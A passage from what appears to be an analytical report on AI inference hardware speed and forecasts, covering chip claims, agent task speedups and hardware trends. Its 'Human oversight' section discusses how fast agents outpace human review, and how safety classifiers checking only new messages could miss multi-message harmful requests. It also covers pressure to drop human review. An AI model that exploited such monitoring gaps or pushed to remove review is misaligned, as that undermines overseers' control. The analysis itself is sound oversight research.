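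Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed* compares the chip with the human brain by timescale. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, and the brain also operates over milliseconds. The chip is not the first to match the brain by that standard, since the analogue neurons in BrainScaleS-2 run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones.

None of this changes an estimate for language models, because the memory arrays that perform the computation cover 0.28 square millimetres and the task doesn't involve storing billions of weights or exchanging results between many chips. The result is evidence that in-memory computing can speed up a small calculation with many sequential steps, which may matter a great deal to a surgeon who needs an up-to-date image of a patient's brain.

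### Tensordyne's 17-fold claim

A more relevant claim comes from the startup Tensordyne (2026), which advertised up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and 13 times the throughput in a June 2026 press release. The company announced that its Napier chip had reached tape-out, but did not mention that the performance figures came from simulation.

Napier saves energy by turning multiplication into addition. It represents numbers by their logarithms, so 8 × 16 becomes 2³ × 2⁴, and the chip only has to add 3 and 4 to get 2⁷, or 128. But a neural network also has to add up the products, which requires converting them back to ordinary numbers.

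The Mitchell approximation, a simple way to convert numbers to logarithms, treats the base-2 logarithm of 1.5 as 0.5 instead of 0.585. Multiplying 1.5 by itself then gives 2 instead of 2.25, an error of 11%. Tensordyne says in its white paper that a correction built into the circuits cuts the error to less than 0.08%.

The 17-fold figure comes from the company's product page, where Tensordyne compares a rack of its chips with an Nvidia GB300 rack. Both run DeepSeek-R1 at 210 tokens a second for each user. The last three rows follow from the others:

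| | Tensordyne rack | Nvidia GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the throughput figure | internal simulations | published benchmark |
| Chips | 288 | 72 |
| Tokens per second | 363,000 | 27,400 |
| Tokens per second per megawatt | 3,000,000 | 183,000 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 121 | 150 |
| Users at once | about 1,730 | about 130 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,260 | 381 |

Tensordyne compares the systems at equal speed per user and counts the power of whole racks, which is better practice than many vendors follow. But lower power accounts for only a factor of 1.2 in the claimed advantage. The rest comes from simulated throughput, which requires each Napier chip to produce 3.3 times as many tokens as a Blackwell GPU. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier Slashes Costs and Boosts Token Rates* puts Napier's peak at 2.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 5 quadrillion for Blackwell.

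Napier's memory is slower too, at 4.7 TB a second compared with about 8, so its advantage would have to come mainly from faster exchanges between chips. Tensordyne puts these at less than 1.5 microseconds on its own network and up to 10 to 13 on Nvidia's. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, which makes 244 exchanges per token at four per layer. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 350 GB, or 4.9 GB for each of 72 chips. The time available for each token then divides up as follows:

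| Milliseconds per token | Napier | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Available at 210 tokens a second | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Reading weights | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Exchanging results | 0.4 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Left for each user's own cache and other work | 3.4 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

Napier has two to three and a half times as long as a Blackwell GPU for the work that grows with the number of users, but only about 60% of the memory bandwidth. By this rough calculation, each Napier chip could serve 1.2 to 2 times as many users as a Blackwell GPU, not 3.3 times. The remaining gap might reflect better use of the hardware. It might also exist because the Nvidia figure includes every inefficiency of a real system, while the Tensordyne figure includes only those in the simulation.

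The Nvidia result used 4-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own extra tokens. Tensordyne doesn't specify the precision or prompt length in its simulation, or whether it used speculative decoding.

In the press release, Tensordyne also promises more than 1,000 tokens a second per user on models with trillions of weights, but at very different settings from those used for the 17-fold figure. Telkom University's *Tensordyne claims massive speed and power improvement over Nvidia* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, gives the company's figure as 1,300 tokens a second for a model with 2 trillion weights. Tensordyne's white paper includes a worked example for such a model with a batch of two. Reading the weights takes 0.51 milliseconds, the arithmetic takes about 0.6 milliseconds, and the 232 exchanges take up to 0.35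 milliseconds.

The company treats the exchanges as a separate limit on speed, but their delay adds to the larger of the other two times, as in the LIMINAL study's formula. The total is 0.95 milliseconds, or about 1,050 tokens a second. Speculative decoding could raise that to 1,300, so that figure is optimistic but not implausible. A buyer shouldn't expect both that speed and 17 times the tokens per watt from the same rack at once.

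The company's figures have also changed, although it had no new chip to measure. HotHardware's *Tensordyne Claims 8x AI Efficiency Boost Over NVIDIA Using Logarithmic Math* covered an earlier claim of an eightfold advantage. In June, Tensordyne put the delay between chips at less than a microsecond, but in its later white paper the figure is up to 1.5 microseconds. According to that white paper, which cites data from August 2026, Napier is in fabrication and its performance "will be verified upon silicon availability". Tensordyne had published no measurements of the chip's performance by early December.

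Tensordyne's Napier should go on sale in the second half of 2027, and by then its baseline, Nvidia's Blackwell, will be out of date. Tensordyne itself cites a July 2026 report by the cloud company CoreWeave that Nvidia's Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. If that held under the same conditions, a 17-fold advantage over Blackwell would be a 1.7-fold advantage over Rubin. Until measurements of Napier are available, it is a reason to watch how long exchanges between chips take, but not to change a forecast.

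### What shared benchmarks contribute

Benchmarks make several of these checks unnecessary by fixing the conditions in advance. MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best known for AI hardware. In its main division, every company runs the same model on the same data and must come close to a reference accuracy. Tests that imitate a live service also limit response times. Companies run the tests themselves, but they must disclose their settings, and other participants review the results.

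The Nvidia figures in Tensordyne's comparison came from InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It plots a system's throughput against the speed each user gets. The whole curve is more informative than one point because a vendor that reports only one can choose the speed at which its lead is largest. InferenceX results are also dated, which matters because new software can improve an old GPU's score.

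A benchmark provides an independent comparison only if both systems run it. In an interview with Investment Reports, Tensordyne's chief executive called MLPerf "the standard" and said the company compared itself with published results on two Llama models. Tensordyne's own figures came from a "bit-accurate simulator". This kind of simulator reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, so it is good evidence of how accurate a model's answers are, but speed and power depend on timing and circuits, which need separate tests.

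Neuromorphic chips are harder to compare. Yik and colleagues identify three obstacles: researchers don't agree on what counts as neuromorphic, they use many incompatible software tools, and the field changes quickly. Their benchmark, NeuroBench, defines tasks without prescribing how to solve them, so it can also test conventional networks. Its system track measures the speed and energy use of real hardware. Its algorithm track runs on any computer and records accuracy, memory use, the share of silent neurons and the number of operations that remain after skipping zeros.

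Operation counts alone can't support an energy claim. If 10% of a layer's inputs spike in each of four time steps, the spiking network performs 60% fewer operations than a conventional one. But with the energy figures from the earlier break-even example, it still uses eight times as much energy.

The four tasks in NeuroBench's algorithm track are learning new spoken words from a few examples, detecting objects with an event camera, decoding movement from brain signals and predicting a chaotic system. These tasks suit the small devices that companies sell neuromorphic chips for, but none involves generating text. A buyer therefore can't use a good NeuroBench score to judge how well a chip would run a language model.

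Few of the chips covered so far have independent results for language models. Artificial Analysis measured Groq's hardware, but on a private system with one request at a time. Customers can time Cerebras's public service themselves. The speeds quoted earlier for the HC1, NorthPole and Loihi 2 come from the people who built the chips or adapted models to them. The results for OpenAI's chip, which TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* analyses, also come from OpenAI itself. The Hardwired-Neurons design and Napier have only simulated speeds, and the Peking University chip has no language-model result. Tensordyne plans to offer customers a beta version of Napier through the cloud, which would give outsiders their first chance to measure it.

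## Work out how much faster a whole task becomes

A buyer can't work out how soon a job will finish from tokens per second alone, even if the figure is reliable. An AI agent is a language model that uses other software, such as a web browser or a test program, to work through a task. A faster chip shortens only the time the agent spends generating tokens. By Amdahl's law, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is now the share of the original time spent generating tokens and s is the speedup of generation.

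Suppose a task takes 10 minutes, with 6 spent generating tokens and 4 spent on tools, tests and waiting. If generation becomes ten times faster, the 6 minutes fall to 0.6, so the whole task takes 4.6 minutes and is about 2.2 times faster. Even if generation took no time, the task would still take 4 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster than before.

A second tenfold speedup saves much less time. After the first, generation takes up only 13% of the task, so another would cut the total from 4.6 minutes to 4.06.

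### Measured shares of agents' time

The share p is highest when tools respond quickly. In *JS²* (2026), the model took 99.9% of the time on short programming exercises but only 60% to 72% on questions that required a web search. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) examined agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. For one agent, the model's planning and reflection took 76% to 96% of the time.

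In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with two mid-sized open models on five benchmarks. Tools took at most 29% of the time. Decode took at least 91% of the model's time, because the system could reuse its cache for most of each prompt. This suits chips that speed up decode more than prefill.

Slow tools lower the share of task time that a faster chip can reduce. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 16% of the time on business database tasks and 37% on web browsing. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), tools on the local machine took 39% of the time for coding and 62% for answering questions from a document collection.

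*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also counts the time to start the agent and its container, the isolated environment it works in. Across 144 coding tasks, start-up took 31% to 48% of the time and the model took 40% to 45%. Preparing containers in advance could avoid much of that delay, and the model's share of the remaining time would be 65% to 80%.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday use. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Generation took 41% of the time between a user's request and the final answer.

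| Study and task | Model's share of time | Speedup from tenfold faster generation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JS²*, short programs | 99.9% | 9.9 | over 700 |
| *OSWorld-Human*, desktop tasks | 76–96% | 3.2–7.4 | 4.2–25 |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 71–98% | 2.8–8.5 | 3.5–50 |
| *SPORK*, databases and browsing | 63–84% | 2.3–4.1 | 2.7–6.3 |
| *JS²*, web search | 60–72% | 2.2–2.8 | 2.5–3.5 |
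| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | at most 61% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, coding with start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, everyday coding | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Most of these speedups are slightly too high, because the model's share usually includes prefill, queues and network delays, which a faster decode chip doesn't remove.

However, the figure for everyday coding may be too low, because Zhu and colleagues count sub-agents as tools, and sub-agents also spend much of their time generating tokens. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool time. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median time for tools was 0.3 seconds. Most requests would therefore speed up by much more than 1.6 times, even though the developers' total waiting time would fall by only about 37%.

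Cerebras has tested the whole-task effect directly. Er reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast service made GPT-5.6 Sol 5.6 times faster on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models. Generation was up to 14 times faster. Rearranging Amdahl's law gives

p = (1 − 1/5.6) ÷ (1 − 1/14) = 88%

If generation sped up by less than 14 times in the test, generation's share of the original task time was above 88%. At 88%, infinitely fast generation would have made the tasks between eight and nine times faster.

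### Delays that slow generation had hidden

Faster generation also exposes delays that used to go unnoticed. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Earlier models produced about 65 tokens a second, so the time servers spent checking and preparing each request hardly mattered. When GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark approached 1,000 tokens a second, users were mostly waiting for those servers, which reprocessed the whole conversation at every step.

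Switching to a connection that stays open and keeps earlier results in memory made agents' work up to 40% faster from start to finish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* says the changes cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and halved the time to the first token.

Zhu and colleagues' data on Codex show how much such delays matter. A typical step starts with a wait of about 3.1 seconds for the first token, then takes 3 seconds to generate 184 tokens at about 61 a second. At 750 tokens a second, generation would take a quarter of a second, but the whole step would still take about 3.4 seconds, down from 6.1. Generating tokens twelve times faster would therefore make the step only 1.8 times faster. Halving the initial wait as well would make the step 3.4 times faster.

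### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast how fast large language models would be in 2030. The median estimate was five times a person's speed in words per minute, with a 50% chance that it would be between 0.5 and 20 times. Steinhardt thought going beyond about five times would have little practical benefit.

Steinhardt used an estimate of 380 words a minute for the speed of human thought. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 8.4 tokens a second.

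| Model or forecast | Tokens per second for one user | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| Codex, median step | 34 | 4 |
| Claude Code, median step | 47 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | about 54 | 6 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 42 (4 to 170) | 5 (0.5 to 20) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |
| Forecast for 2030, at five times the cost | 1,060 | 125 |
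| Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | 3,431 | 410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's HC1 | 16,960 | 2,000 |

Ordinary services had thus reached the median forecast by 2026, four years early, and Ultrafast was well above the upper end of the range.

The multiples depend heavily on how tokens and thoughts are converted into words. Steinhardt suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would reduce Ultrafast's multiple from 89 to 59. The figure of 380 words a minute is for abbreviated inner speech. Written out in full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute, and Ultrafast would be only eight times as fast as a person. A model may also need more words than a person to solve the same problem, so none of these numbers measures how quickly the model does useful work.

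The forecast of 125 times human speed comes from the rule in the section on GPU clusters, that k times the cost per token gives k² times the speed. The rule predicts a fourfold speedup for twice the cost, which is more than current prices offer. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $80 per million output tokens for running Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, twice the standard price of $40 given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. However, these prices also include whatever margin the company chooses.

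Extra speed also reduces the number of copies an operator can run. Steinhardt expected that the company training such a model could run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed is a 25-fold increase, so k = 5. Under the rule, one copy then replaces k³, or 125, copies, which leaves 14,400. Steinhardt's figure was 360,000, but that many copies at the higher speed would produce more tokens in total than before, whereas under the rule total output should fall to a fifth.

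### The dispute over speed superintelligence

A speed superintelligence would think much as people do but thousands or millions of times faster. Sceptics doubt that models like today's can get there, mainly because thinking is sequential. More chips can make a model wider or run more copies, but tokens and layers still have to be computed in order, and clock rates have stalled. The brain makes up for slow neurons by being shallow. It can recognise an object in less than 300 milliseconds through about ten synapses in a row, whereas a large model has around 100 layers.

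Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, takes the opposite view in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. The essay starts from a Cerebras demonstration in which a 70-billion-weight model ran at 1,500 tokens a second and completed a task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut that time to 10 milliseconds.

The argument is easiest to follow as a product:

time = tokens needed × layers per token × time per layer

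Developers can reduce all three factors, though sceptics mostly discuss the last, the time per layer. Programming languages designed for AI could express a program in fewer tokens, and a larger vocabulary could put more of the program into each token. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could reduce the number of layers. Weights built into the chip and more aggressive cooling would shorten the time per layer. A fivefold reduction in tokens, a fivefold reduction in layers and sixfold faster layers would together give the 150-fold speedup Gwern has in mind. To recover some of the lost quality, an operator could run ten small models in parallel and pick the best answer.

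Taalas's HC1 makes part of this plausible. The demonstration ran at 1,500 tokens a second and could have used up to 2,250 tokens, which the HC1 would generate in 133 milliseconds. To finish in 10 milliseconds, the answer would have to fit in 170 tokens. But the HC1 runs a model with only 8 billion weights, and nobody has shown that all these savings can be combined without making the model much worse. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly.

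The deployments of 2026 contradict the stronger sceptical claim, that future models would hardly be faster than earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast is about 90 times as fast as GPT-4 was in April 2023, and almost none of that gain came from clock rates. Specialised chips aren't the only way to gain speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell GPUs run GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster than its standard service.

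The sceptics are still right to doubt a millionfold speedup, since even the HC1 is only about 2,000 times as fast as a person by Steinhardt's measure. Very fast service is also scarce. According to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), Cerebras's chief executive said demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity and had led to usage limits. For planning, it is reasonable to assume about 100 times human speed for the fastest frontier services and about five times for most of the tokens people buy.

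### AI research

AI research matters most for safety, because faster research could bring more capable systems before people have prepared for them. Some of the work waits mainly for tokens: reading papers, writing code, analysing results and proving theorems. Other work waits for experiments. Suppose an agent generates tokens for an hour and then runs one experiment:

| Experiment | Total time now | With tenfold faster generation | Speedup |
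|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof, 2 minutes | 62 minutes | 8 minutes | 7.8 |
| Small test, 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.5 |
| Overnight training run, 8 hours | 9 hours | 8.1 hours | 1.1 |

Steinhardt made a similar distinction in 2023, expecting the largest gains in mathematics, where a system can check its work automatically and needs no outside data. In machine learning, Steinhardt expected models to run experiments and write them up, while people directed the work and evaluated the results.

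OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to let them run several rounds in one working day. This could happen if token generation took up most of the night, or if the experiments were short and researchers left them overnight for convenience. If each experiment needs eight hours of training, Ultrafast can't shorten that training. OpenAI sells the service and gives no measurements of research output.

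Some experiments do consist largely of generating tokens, such as testing a model's abilities or training it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and learns from their scores. Cerebras ran the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, through GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast in about 11 hours. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours, though the two models may have written answers of different lengths.

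Computing power can become the limit even when individual experiments are short. If a laboratory's chips can run 20 experiments a day and already do so, agents that propose 200 a day will mostly lengthen the queue. Faster agents could still help by choosing better experiments. During an eight-hour run, an agent can generate about 1.6 million tokens at 54 a second, or 21.6 million at 750. How much the extra tokens improve the choice is probably the most important unknown here, and it can't be worked out from a chip's specifications.

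### Human oversight

Waiting for the user already takes up most of the time in many sessions. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it took 92% of the total time, or 64% with each pause capped at an hour. With that cap, making generation ten times faster would raise the share spent waiting to 74%. The whole session would be only 13% shorter, unless users also answered faster or let agents work for longer without them.

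Nobody can read everything a fast agent writes. At 750 tokens a second, one minute of output is about 34,000 words, which takes nearly two hours to read at 300 words a minute. At the standard 54 tokens a second, a minute's output still takes eight minutes to read. A supervisor therefore has to rely on summaries, samples or AI monitors. The monitors can run on fast chips too, but they then need to be reliable enough to work without a person checking each decision.

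Errors can also build up sooner. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model might work for several human-equivalent days before it needed correction. If that means three eight-hour days, a model working at five times human speed would need correction about every five hours, and one working at Ultrafast's 89 times human speed would need it every 16 minutes.

Speed can help the supervisor as well. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er says that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. A person who stays with one task may notice mistakes that someone supervising five agents would miss. OpenAI also uses Ultrafast to diagnose system failures as they happen, and says its engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment.

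Safety checks add to the delay, so engineers have a reason to shorten them. As part of OpenAI's work on faster connections, Yu and Nathan's team changed some safety classifiers to check only the new part of a conversation. This saves time, but the classifiers could miss a harmful request spread over several messages unless they keep enough information about the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause some of the longest delays around Codex's tool calls, and they recommend faster automatic approval.

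The pressure to remove human review will grow with serial speed. Suppose an agent generates tokens for 10 minutes and a person then reviews the result for 2. Skipping the review would make the task 1.2 times faster. If generation took 1 minute instead, skipping the review would make the task three times faster.

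## Decide what to change in a forecast of hardware progress

The calculations so far apply to existing chips and designs. A forecast also needs the rate at which chips will improve, which forecasters usually estimate by extending a trend (assumption 6). A new kind of chip can change the forecast in two ways. A one-off gain raises the trend line without changing its slope. A new source of improvement that engineers can draw on in every generation makes the line steeper.

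### Convert a one-off gain into years

The size of a one-off gain is easiest to judge as the time the trend would have needed to produce it:

years = doubling time × log₂(gain)

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so it equals 6.6 years of a trend that doubles every two years.

The doubling time depends on which quantity is being forecast. Epoch AI finds that the rate at which AI chips do 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 2.3 years, and Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives two years for energy efficiency. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold and the computation used to train frontier language models, both tracked in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), grow much faster because companies also buy more chips.

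Algorithms improve even faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much computation to train a model of a given ability as they did the year before.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Years of progress in a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 2.3 years | 7.6 |
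| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 2 years | 6.6 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 5.6 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Computation for training frontier models | 5.2 months | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4.6 months | 1.3 |

A forecast of what AI models can do depends on the last two rows together. Training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress makes each unit of it six times as effective, so effective computation grows about 30-fold a year. Even a chip that made all training ten times cheaper would bring the forecast capabilities forward by only about eight months.

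The sixfold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three other estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, a tenfold hardware gain equals 2.1 years of algorithmic progress instead of 1.3. Epoch AI makes such estimates by comparing models' scores on a capability index with their training computation, and separating the effect of more computation from that of better software. But laboratories usually keep their training computation secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated it for Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If those overestimates have grown over time, the method attributes some algorithmic gains to computation and so underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

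Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new algorithms. A one-off hardware gain could therefore also speed up algorithmic progress, though nobody has measured this effect well.

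A faster rate of improvement takes years to make a large difference. Suppose a new kind of hardware improves by 60% a year while the old kind improves by 40%, and both start level. The new kind is about twice as good after five years and ten times as good after about 17. Showing that it improves faster requires measurements of several generations on the same task, so a single chip isn't enough, however fast it is.

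Forecasters should also allow for slow adoption. If a tenth of the electricity in data centres goes to chips that do ten times as much work per watt, total output rises 1.9-fold. That equals 1.9 years of GPU progress, compared with 6.6 years if all the electricity went to the new chips. Delays reduce the gain too. If the tenfold chip goes on sale two years late, GPUs will have doubled their work per watt in the meantime, and the remaining fivefold lead equals 4.6 years of progress.

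### Where past gains came from

The smooth trend in AI chips hides a series of one-off gains. At a chip conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold rise in the peak speed of the company's chips over ten years. The slides, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning*, list gains from number formats, complex instructions, smaller transistors and sparsity. A later version, which the National Academies published, covers a 5,000-fold rise in 12 years:

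| Source of the gain | Factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1 |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1 |

Together these factors raised peak speed 4,800-fold, or one doubling a year. Without the gain from number formats, peak speed would have doubled every 20 months. With only smaller transistors and larger chips, it would have doubled every 4.6 years. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

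The largest gain, from using fewer bits per number, will be hard to repeat. The energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of 16. But Dally told The Next Platform that accuracy mostly starts to suffer appreciably below four bits. Developers can train models to tolerate fewer bits, and the language model on Loihi 2 uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Even so, designers who start from four bits can halve the number only twice before reaching one.

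The energy savings from complex instructions are nearly exhausted too. A chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction, and a complex instruction spreads that overhead over many operations. If fetching and decoding take 30 picojoules and each operation takes 1, the total per operation is 31 picojoules with one operation per instruction and 1.3 with 100. Removing the remaining overhead would save less than a quarter of the energy.

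Sparsity has more room for improvement. Nvidia's version skips half the weights, which at most doubles the speed. Richter and colleagues' language model skipped 70% of its weight operations and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, which would allow a 3.3-fold gain if the hardware could skip all that work with no overhead. But the model was small, and larger models may not tolerate as much sparsity.

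Chips can't grow much further either. A lithography machine can print only about 850 square millimetres at once, and the largest AI chips already fill most of that area. Makers can join several chips in one package or, as Cerebras does, keep the wafer whole.

The gain from smaller transistors is surprisingly small. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates what happens when engineers move a chip from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. The article's model extends Amdahl's law:

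speedup = 1 ÷ (m/1 + c/14.5 + d/2.6)

In the case meant to represent language models, arithmetic is the bottleneck for 64% of the time (c). The new process fits 6.7 times as many circuits into the same area and runs them 2.2 times as fast, which makes this part 14.5 times faster. Delays are the bottleneck for another 10% (d), which speeds up about 2.6-fold. Memory bandwidth is the bottleneck for the remaining 26% (m), which doesn't speed up. The overall gain over three generations is 2.9-fold, compared with eightfold under a simple reading of Moore's law. Generating text for one user depends even more on memory, so it would gain less.

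### Why returns to specialisation diminish

Specialised chips seem to offer a way around slow progress in transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tested this with thousands of chip data sheets. They divided each chip's total gain by the gain expected from its better transistors alone, and called the result the chip specialisation return.

Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per unit of area in a few years. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves only 1.7 for better design. The big gain from specialisation had come earlier, when miners moved from ordinary processors to dedicated chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this gain a "non-recurring boost". Graphics processors similarly became up to 16 times as fast at drawing games, but better design contributed a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6.

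SIGARCH, a group of computer architects, attributes most of this to two causes. Some tasks, like Bitcoin's fixed calculation, have few sensible hardware designs, so engineers soon find a good one. Other tasks run faster mainly when chips have more parallel circuits, which need more transistors. Once transistors stop improving, chips for both kinds of task approach a limit called the accelerator wall.

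Neural networks did better in the study. Their specialisation return on reprogrammable chips rose up to sixfold, because researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculations. Fuchs and Wentzlaff nevertheless projected that this group would get only another 2.1 to 3.4 times faster. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres, but manufacturers have since reached 3 nanometres.

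Dally's figures suggest that AI chips have not hit the wall so far. Smaller transistors and larger chips account for a factor of 6 in the 4,800-fold gain, so by Fuchs and Wentzlaff's measure the specialisation return was about 800. But much of that return came from simplifying the task, by multiplying 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. AI developers, unlike Bitcoin miners, could change the calculation because they could retrain models to suit the hardware. Whether AI chips hit the wall therefore depends on how much further models can adapt, through more sparsity or fewer bits, without getting worse.

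### How efficient ordinary transistors can become

Physics sets a second limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate it for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch in one 4-bit operation, and the formula includes one wire for each. Q is the energy to switch a transistor, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

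These are all uncertain. For example, N could be from 30 to 3,000, because a real chip needs control circuits as well as a multiplier. In the middle of all the ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so better switches alone would save only half the energy.

Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After an adjustment for precision, that is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2037, the low end of the range around 2033 and the high end around 2042.

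The limit matters more as chips get cheaper. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If manufacturing costs fell a hundredfold, electricity would become the main expense, and only better energy efficiency could make computation much cheaper.

### Whether new architectures escape both limits

Neither argument rules out gains from new kinds of hardware. The accelerator wall applies within one type of chip, and moving to another type can bring a new boost. The energy estimate excludes analogue circuits, optical connections, in-memory computing and reversible logic, which would recover the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat.

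Falling outside an estimate doesn't make a technology better than the limit. The large analogue array in the earlier illustration used 0.006 picojoules per multiplication. The central CMOS limit is about 0.0004 picojoules for a 4-bit multiplication and its addition, so conventional chips could eventually be some 14 times as efficient as that array. Superconducting logic has a similar problem. With cooling included, a junction uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, at least 40 times what Ho and colleagues think a transistor could reach. (Superconducting wires would save some of it back.)

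The stronger case for these technologies is that they could arrive sooner. Running 95% of a model's multiplications on analogue arrays would give the 17-fold energy saving described earlier, equal to eight years of the trend. Running 80% would give a saving equal to less than five years. Either would be a large shift if someone can build arrays big enough for a useful model.

There is little evidence yet for a steeper trend, which would require memory devices, converters or optical parts to keep improving faster than transistors do. None of the analogue, optical or superconducting chips in the earlier sections has been measured on the same language model over successive generations. The existing trend also includes gains from one-off changes, so a new change may only replace those that are running out. Adding its full benefit to that trend would count some of the progress twice.

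### What a fresh design gained: OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a good test of how much a new design can gain over GPUs that are already specialised for AI. OpenAI and Broadcom designed it solely to run language models. It uses ordinary digital circuits and fetches its weights from HBM, so it doesn't break assumption 1.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 on one model and the newer GB300 on two. None of the systems used speculative decoding:

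| Model | Baseline | Gain in peak work per watt | Time for a whole answer (seconds) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.03, against 1.80 | 1,459, against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 1.65, against 5.99 | 700, against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 1.56, against 5.31 | 694, against 182 |

These results come from real chips, but the power figures need correcting because OpenAI used each chip's rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for the GB300, rather than the power of the whole system. SemiAnalysis puts a system of 128 Jalapeños at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. A GB300 rack draws about 150 kilowatts for 72 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. With whole-system power, Jalapeño's work per watt falls from 1.7 to 1.4 times the GB300's for DeepSeek R1, and from 1.5 to 1.3 times for Kimi K2.5.

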